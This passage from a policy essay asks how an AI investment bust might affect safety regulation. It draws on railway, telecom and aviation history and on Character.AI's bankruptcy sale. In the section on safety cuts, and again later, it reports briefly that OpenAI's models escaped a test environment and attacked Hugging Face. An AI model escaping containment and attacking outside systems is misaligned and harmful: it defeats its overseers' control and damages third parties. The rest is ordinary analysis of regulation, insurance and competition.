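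Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, had made the same argument in September. He said companies that wanted both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name". Stigler was similarly suspicious of regulation that industries ask for.

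Ferguson's argument is stronger against the slowdown than against the safety rules. The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would require outside audits only of the leading developers, so it would add little to a newcomer's costs. New York's revenue threshold has the same effect. But a joint slowdown would let the leaders spend less on training without losing ground to each other. That has become more attractive since lenders grew cautious. If the essay came before the fall, this cannot have been the original motive unless the companies saw the fall coming. Gomez also has a commercial interest, since his company competes with the ones he accuses.

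In July Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill for a narrower exemption that would ease cooperation on security threats. An exemption for a slowdown would need some way to check that the companies were keeping to the slowdown, and they disagree on what to measure. In late November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that companies could easily game that measure and that it misses much of what makes a model capable.

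### How far AI resembles the older industries

The table marks how closely AI matches railways, telecoms and aviation on six features that affected what happened after their crashes.

| Feature | Railways, telecoms and aviation | AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | Heavy spending on networks or fleets before much revenue | Heavy spending on training and data centres before much revenue | Alike |
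| Life of the assets | Track and fibre last for decades | Chips stay competitive for one to three years | Unlike |
| Ease of inspection | Inspectors can test a brake or examine a signal box | No agreed test shows that a model is safe | Unlike |
| Accident statistics | Deaths per journey in transport, outages in telecoms | New incident reports, with no rates | Partly alike |
| International competition | Little on land, strong among aircraft makers | Strong between American and Chinese developers | Partly alike |
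| Copying | Nobody can copy a railway or an airliner for free | Anyone can copy a published model | Unlike |

The AI market most resembles the earlier booms in its cost structure. A neocloud owes interest on its chips whether or not anyone rents them, so it gains from any rent above its running costs, as did the railroads that fought over grain from Chicago. The price of renting one popular Nvidia chip, the H100, fell about 57% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025, according to Feeley. Better chips had arrived by then, so competition among owners explains only part of the fall. But each answer from a model uses chips and electricity, so an extra customer costs an AI company more than an extra passenger costs a railway.

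Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, argues in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that the public could miss the usual benefit of a bust because AI chips do not last as long as railroad track or fibre. He points out that track from the 1880s was still worth using in the 1920s, and that much of the fibre from the 1990s is still in service. Investors lost their money, but farmers and internet companies kept the benefit of the networks. He says chips wear out under heavy use and fall behind newer ones within one to three years. A newcomer could buy a bankrupt data centre's old chips cheaply and still be unable to compete. Only companies with large and steady cash flows could keep replacing them, and he names Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta.

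Kshirsagar also expects AI's owners to keep more of the gains. A railroad charged by weight and distance, had little idea which farms were most profitable and found it hard to go into farming. A cloud company can see which of its customers' products make heavy use of its models, and it can launch competing ones. Regulators eventually limited railroad and electricity rates, but nothing similar limits what AI companies charge. Kshirsagar thinks the owners' larger share might prevent a bust by bringing in enough revenue to pay for construction.

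His claim about chips is right for the race to build the best models but too strong as a general rule. An H100 that rents for 43% of its former price is still worth running if the rent covers power and staff. McNulty estimates that roughly 9% of such chips fail each year. At that rate, about three-quarters would still work after three years without repairs. Data centres also include assets that last longer than chips. Feeley expects buyers to pay mainly for sites that already have power, and Nscale's trouble in Essex shows how scarce those sites can be. Kshirsagar's description of developers as tied to single cloud companies is out of date, now that Anthropic has public shareholders and Nvidia backs leases for OpenAI.

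Short-lived chips could also make a shakeout faster. Surplus chips lose their value within a few years, and a company that cannot raise money for new ones drops out of the market, whereas surplus railroad track kept pushing rates down until someone bought it.

Inspection is harder for AI than it was in any of the older industries. In 1889 Parliament could list five conditions for a good train brake, and an inspector could check them on the spot. A tester can show that a model can do something dangerous, but a model that passes has only behaved well in the situations the tester thought of. Legislators have therefore let developers write their own safety frameworks, as merging railroads write their own safety plans. Officials also rely on the company's help to test a model before release, much as the FAA relies on Boeing.

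AI accident records are starting to exist. Reporting duties in California and New York resemble the FCC's rules on network outages more than transport statistics, because they count events without relating them to use. AI has no equivalent of a flight or a train-mile from which to calculate an accident rate. California also keeps the reports out of the public record and plans to publish only anonymised summaries, which limits what researchers can learn about each company. Many of the harms that most worry legislators have never happened, so even complete records could not show how likely they are.

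AI developers can argue that strict American rules would help Chinese competitors. Nobody could make a similar argument to Parliament against compulsory railway brakes, because Victorian railways had no foreign rivals. AI is closer to aircraft manufacturing, where Boeing rushed out the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus. But the FAA can refuse to certify a foreign aircraft, whereas users can download many foreign AI models.

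The copying of AI models has no real precedent in the earlier industries. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone with suitable computers can then run it. Kshirsagar hopes these open-weight models will remain useful after a bust, as fibre did, but they would also remain available after any safety order. The Aeronautics Branch could take a faulty Fokker airliner out of passenger service in 1931, and the Commerce Department could make Anthropic withdraw its models in June 2026 because Anthropic controlled access to them. Neither method works on copies that thousands of people already hold, and if the developer has gone bankrupt, people harmed by those copies may have nobody to sue.

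## Which dynamics would recur if the AI sector consolidates

Character.AI, which lets people chat with AI-generated characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, within a week of the market's peak. KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* puts its assets and liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each. Six days of falling Nvidia shares cannot have caused its failure, and it doesn't compete with the frontier developers. But its sale shows how a court, a buyer and state officials handle a failed AI company, which is relevant to several of the dynamics that followed earlier crashes.

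### Cutting safety work to save money

Financial trouble made small airlines somewhat less safe, but Rose found no clear effect at the largest ones. AI developers can cut testing unnoticed as easily as airlines can cut maintenance. A developer that spends one week instead of four looking for dangerous behaviour in a new model saves money immediately, and its users see the same product.

In *After the AI Crash*, a report from a policy group at Vanderbilt University, Ramzanali (2026) expects the big technology companies to respond to a crash by pausing spending on cost centres, including research. Safety work is also a cost centre. However, a frontier developer spends far more on computing than on safety staff, so one running out of cash would probably cancel its next training run first, which would also remove the need to test that model. Safety cuts would be more dangerous for models already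 in service, which still need people to watch for misuse and fix faults.

Several changes to OpenAI's safety work in 2026 look like the start of such cuts. In July its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company merged safety with research, Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had closed its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The report came weeks after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI denied closing the team, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Both accounts agree that separate senior staff now lead the work on biological and cyber risks. Nobody seems to have lost a job, and the company described the change as streamlining before its stock market listing.

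Other departures had different causes. Researchers resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic in February with public warnings (Barrett 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). In October OpenAI defended dismissing safety researchers for a "breach of trust", and the researchers said the dismissals would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). Competition had already weakened one promise during the boom, when OpenAI changed its published safety framework in April 2025 to let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

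None of this is good evidence that lack of cash leads to safety cuts, because most of it happened while money was plentiful. It looks more like Madsen's finding that airlines close to a profit target took more risks. Safety cuts are likely at small developers that cannot raise money and uncertain at the largest, which can still sell shares. Disclosures under California's law can help check this, because large developers must publish and explain any important change to their safety frameworks. This judgement is wrong if developers that lose funding keep their frameworks and safety staff while richer rivals weaken theirs.

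### Combining two developers' safety work

Union Pacific's takeover of Southern Pacific was dangerous because crews immediately had to work with unfamiliar rules and computers. An AI company that buys another has less need to rush, since it can leave each model running on its own system. The risk comes from losing the staff who trained the models. Test reports contain some of what a developer knows about a model, but these staff also know which faults they fixed and which they only hid. They can leave easily because California does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

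The buyer of Character.AI's platform is an extreme case because it has no safety team of its own to combine with the old one. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, came into existence on 13 November and that Character.AI chose it to open the bidding a day later. The judge made Character.AI reveal that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind it. Smirks and Pangs promised to maintain Character.AI's safety standards, but whether it can keep that promise depends on which staff and records come with the models.

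Some useful records exist. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, says Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had tracked the source of each model's transferred training data and which consents applied. A buyer would need similar records of past safety tests and known faults.

Larger mergers and takeovers are possible. According to Ramzanali, some observers saw SpaceX's merger with xAI in early 2026 as a rescue. MacCarthy (2025), in *Policymakers Have to Prepare Now for When the AI Bubble Bursts*, suggested that if OpenAI failed, Microsoft would probably take over its operations, technology and engineers. Microsoft has worked with OpenAI's models for years, so it would start with much more knowledge of them than an outside buyer.

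Disruption is fairly likely after one frontier developer hurriedly buys another, and less likely when the buyer leaves the acquired service alone. Evidence against this forecast would be a merged developer that kept most of its safety staff for two years and had no more incidents than the two companies had before the merger. Outsiders may struggle to check this because California keeps incident reports confidential.

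### Licences that keep rivals out

In 1938, existing airlines won a right to their routes, and new competitors had to prove that the public needed their service. A similar rule could emerge in AI only if a few companies had enough at stake to lobby for it and the rule burdened newcomers more than incumbents.

AI easily meets the first condition. Ramzanali cites figures from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures that give Anthropic 40% of revenue from foundation models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. American competition authorities measure concentration by adding the squares of the market shares. These three alone give

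40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770,

well above the 1,800 at which the authorities call a market highly concentrated. If each company's benefit from a rule matched its market share, Anthropic would gain by paying for a whole lobbying campaign, even one that cost nearly 40% of what the industry could expect to gain.

The second condition is in doubt. The laws and bills of 2026 mostly exempt small developers. A licence would also not fully keep competitors out, because users can download open-weight models from companies that never applied for one. The largest developers and their investors also disagree about regulation. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI backed a political fund that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict state rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports regulation. A shakeout would leave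 fewer companies, which might find it easier to agree.

Companies will therefore almost certainly try to shape licensing, as the antitrust dispute already suggests, but a rule that shuts out competitors is only moderately likely. Fear of such a rule would prove mistaken if Congress passed a licensing law and new developers still entered the market about as often as before.

### Pleas for more time

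American railroads won 31 more months to fit safer couplers and brakes, partly by pointing to the depression of the 1890s. AI companies could seek a similar delay only where a requirement is expensive and has a deadline that someone has the power to extend. They would most likely try to delay the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

Financial hardship would be a weak argument for the biggest companies. An audit costing $10 million a year would take 2% of the revenue of a developer at the $500 million threshold in New York's law, but only 0.02% of OpenAI's. Large developers would do better to argue that there are too few qualified auditors or no agreed tests. Railroads made similar technical arguments when they delayed positive train control.

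Legislators can also grant delays when investment is strong. In August 2025, while AI investment was booming, Colorado postponed its law on high-risk AI systems by five months, to the end of June 2026. A crash may therefore add little to the chance of a delay, though it would strengthen smaller developers' case for one. Delays also matter more in AI than they did on the railways, because a 31-month extension would span several generations of models.

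Bankruptcy can create the opposite problem by rushing a sale. Character.AI expects to complete its sale on about 31 December, 80 days after it filed. The court's deadline for objections was 18 November, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The US Trustee, the official who oversees bankruptcy cases, gave notice of appointing a privacy ombudsman to advise on the sale that same day, according to Jones's list of court filings. The auction followed 13 days later. Jones accepts that the assets lose value over time, but thinks the court should have paused the sale to find out how the company built its models.

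Companies look very likely to ask for delays to AI rules. If several developers are in financial trouble in 2028 and the Illinois audits still begin on time, that would be good evidence that a crash does not help companies win delays.

### Waiting for a disaster

Parliament made better train brakes compulsory only after the 1889 Armagh rail disaster, although they had been available for years. Congress likewise has AI proposals before it but has passed none of them. Several states, however, have already legislated without a catastrophe. Disclosure rules therefore do not always wait for a disaster, though compulsory tests and safeguards still may.

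The attack on Hugging Face might have led to a federal law, but by early December it had not. Birkland's work on nuclear accidents suggests this is because legislators respond less to damage people cannot see. A death can move them to pass a narrow law. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued the company. In October 2025 California required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

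A financial crash would probably produce financial rules first, as most of the crashes in Banner's history did. Binding federal standards for testing models will more likely follow an accident with identifiable victims and a clear cause. This prediction would be wrong if Congress made such tests compulsory before an accident. Waiting for accidents before regulating led to deaths on the railways, but each collision threatened only the people on or near the trains, and engineers could learn from it. Waiting is a much worse way to deal with harms such as an engineered pandemic, where the first accident could be enormous.

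### Stranded claims and the next owner of the model

After an unwanted railway line was sold, the victims of the Lac-Mégantic derailment had claims against a company that could not pay them. People harmed by AI would face the same problem whenever a developer caused more harm than its assets and insurance could cover. Character.AI is an example of how a sale can separate a developer's assets from the claims against it.

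American bankruptcy law lets a company sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims, as Character.AI proposed to do. People with claims must then seek payment from the sale money rather than from the buyer. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs won the platform, brand and AI models for more than $32 million. Disney won some legal claims held by Character.AI and a licence to some of its intellectual property for $20 million. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

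The two bids total at least $52 million, which would just cover the company's liabilities if they are $50 million, the low end of its estimate. If liabilities are $100 million, creditors would get about 52 cents on the dollar, before the costs of the case and leaving aside any debts the buyer takes on. Families who had already settled may be better off than people who discover a harm later.

It is also hard to say what a bankrupt developer owns. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), bankruptcy law covers almost everything in which a company has a legal interest. But an AI system may combine the company's own code with data, computing and model weights that it only licenses. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* warns that a company may be unable to transfer some of these assets without consent. The firm calls the US liquidation of Builder.ai's parent, which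 began in June 2025, the first prominent AI insolvency of the current cycle.

State officials have tried to get the court to consider more than the price. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for handling users' data in October, and that a 48-page draft sale contract included none of them. In November the states asked the judge to exclude sensitive data from the sale, along with any models trained on it. They cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had ordered companies to destroy models, including a model built with data from children under 13.

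Character.AI says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. The states estimate that 2.1 million American accounts belong to minors, Harrison Dupré reports. But Jones points out that leaving out the chats does not remove what a model has already learned from them. Models can sometimes reproduce personal details from their training data.

These objections are about privacy. If the company for sale had a model that could help someone attack computer networks, the judge would still mainly look for the best price. A railroad needs the Surface Transportation Board's approval to buy another, and the board considers safety. A foreign buyer of an AI company could face a national security review, but no American statute requires a domestic buyer to show it can keep dangerous model weights secure. Weights are also easy to copy, so the old owner or its cloud provider may still have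 them after the sale.

A frontier developer could leave victims unpaid if the harm were large enough. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argued that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would bankrupt most frontier start-ups, with Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, as a possible exception. That valuation is out of date. The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI filed for flotations in June 2026 with expected valuations of up to $1 trillion, and $20 billion is 2% of $1 trillion. A high share price is still a poor guarantee for victims, because it would fall after the accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also noted that much of OpenAI's value lay in its staff and other intangible assets, which creditors cannot easily sell.

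Insurance may not fill the gap. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

Stranded claims are very likely among small developers but unlikely among frontier developers unless there is a catastrophe or share prices fall much further. The Character.AI case will be an early test. If the people harmed by its chatbots are fully compensated, or the court keeps the disputed models out of the sale, bankruptcy law protects the public better than this forecast suggests.

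### Plans for after an AI crash

Ramzanali's report is the most detailed plan for what Congress should do after an AI crash. He wrote it because a crisis leaves legislators little time to design reforms. In an interview, *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix, 2026), he cited the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 crisis partly because Elizabeth Warren had already proposed such an agency. Kingdon makes the same point about having proposals ready when an opportunity comes.

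He recommends that the government buy data centres from bankrupt neoclouds and other failed owners and turn them into a public cloud. The national laboratories, which already run large computers, could manage it, and researchers could apply for time on it. He warns government bidders against pushing up the price.

The weakness of this plan is that the assets may not last. Harvard's Shane Greenstein told Transformer that developers expect AI data centres to stay useful for perhaps three to five years, and that the chips are poorly suited to most other computing. If an agency took a year to get possession, the public would have two to four years of use. MacCarthy prefers to buy power plants and grid connections that failed AI projects leave behind, because other customers could use them. He also wants public money to go to practical uses of AI rather than larger models, which he thought had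 little room left to improve. Models have improved a great deal since he wrote that in November 2025.

Ramzanali's second proposal would bar companies that develop AI models or software from owning data centres, chip businesses or power plants. He models it on the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banks from investment banks. Google would have to sell its cloud business, Nvidia would have to sell its stakes in AI developers, and SpaceX would have to undo its merger with xAI. Ramzanali argues that chip and cloud companies would then have less reason to subsidise developers that buy from them, so a boom would grow more slowly.

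There are historical reasons for caution about separating AI developers from cloud companies. Congress separated airlines from aircraft makers in 1934, but Johnson thinks the upheaval of that period changed little in the long run. Congress repealed the main parts of Glass-Steagall in 1999, after the law had been weakened for decades. Separation could also leave a developer without a rich parent company to pay for an accident, which would make the judgment-proof problem worse. But a cloud company with no model of its own to protect might be more willing to report a dangerous customer.

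The third proposal is a new agency to regulate digital markets on privacy, competition and transparency. Ramzanali suggests regulating foundation models, cloud computing and chips somewhat like utilities, with rules against discriminating between customers. He also lists entry requirements among utility regulators' traditional tools, but the airlines' protected routes of 1938 show the risk of controlling who may enter a market.

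The forecast behind the report could be wrong too. Ramzanali told Hendrix he was most uncertain about how quickly businesses would pay for AI. He cites J.P. Morgan's estimate that the industry needs $650 billion a year in revenue to justify its investment. OpenAI's revenue is now about $50 billion a year, which is less than 8% of that amount but more than double the annual rate of about $20 billion expected for the end of 2025.

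These plans include almost nothing on safety. None of Ramzanali's eight recommendations deals with testing models, although he would make cloud companies check who their customers are, which could help catch misuse. He mentions terrorism with AI-designed biological weapons only as a different crisis that also needs planning. MacCarthy's three proposals cover electricity bills, energy assets and uses of AI. Economists and competition lawyers who write about a crash mostly treat it as a threat to jobs, savings and markets, so their plans would give Congress few safety measures to adopt afterward.

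### Remedies that could carry over

Some of the remedies from the older industries would fit AI with modest changes.

| Earlier remedy | Possible AI version | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Safety integration plans for merging railroads, 2002 | Merging developers state who will monitor each model, which tests they will repeat and how many safety staff they will keep | No agency has clear power to demand or reject a plan |
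| Minimum insurance for Canadian railways based on cargo, 2015 | Compulsory cover that rises with what a model can do | Insurers have little data on rare harms, and some want to exclude AI |
| Canadian levy on crude oil, 2015 | A charge on large training runs, to pay for losses above the insurance | Nobody knows how large the fund should be |
| New safety loans ranked ahead of old debts in Britain, 1889 | Priority for lenders who pay to monitor a bankrupt developer's models | Existing lenders would recover less |
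| Federal Railroad Administration's advice to the Surface Transportation Board | An independent expert who reports to the bankruptcy judge before a sale of model weights | Congress would have to write the duty into bankruptcy law |

Integration plans are the easiest measure to copy because they do not require officials to agree on what makes a model safe. Their value would depend on the reviewers, as it does for railroads.

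*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) proposed compulsory insurance for developers who publish their models' weights, with premiums linked to each model's biological capabilities. Developers would have a reason to hire the best outside evaluators, because a convincing test would lower the premium. Published models can remain in use after their developer closes, so the policy would also have to cover claims made after the closure.

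An insurance requirement would weigh more heavily on small developers. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm. A fair premium would be $20 million a year, which is 0.04% of OpenAI's revenue but 20% of the revenue of a developer with $100 million in revenue. A flat requirement would therefore speed up consolidation, while one based on model capability would spare small companies with harmless models.

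The law already allows a privacy ombudsman in cases like Character.AI's, which is a close precedent for appointing a bankruptcy expert on model safety. The expert could check who would get copies of the weights and whether the buyer could protect them. The timing of the appointment would matter as much as the power to make it. The railroad rule on integration plans took effect more than five years after Union Pacific bought Southern Pacific, and Character.AI expects to go from filing to sale in less than three months.
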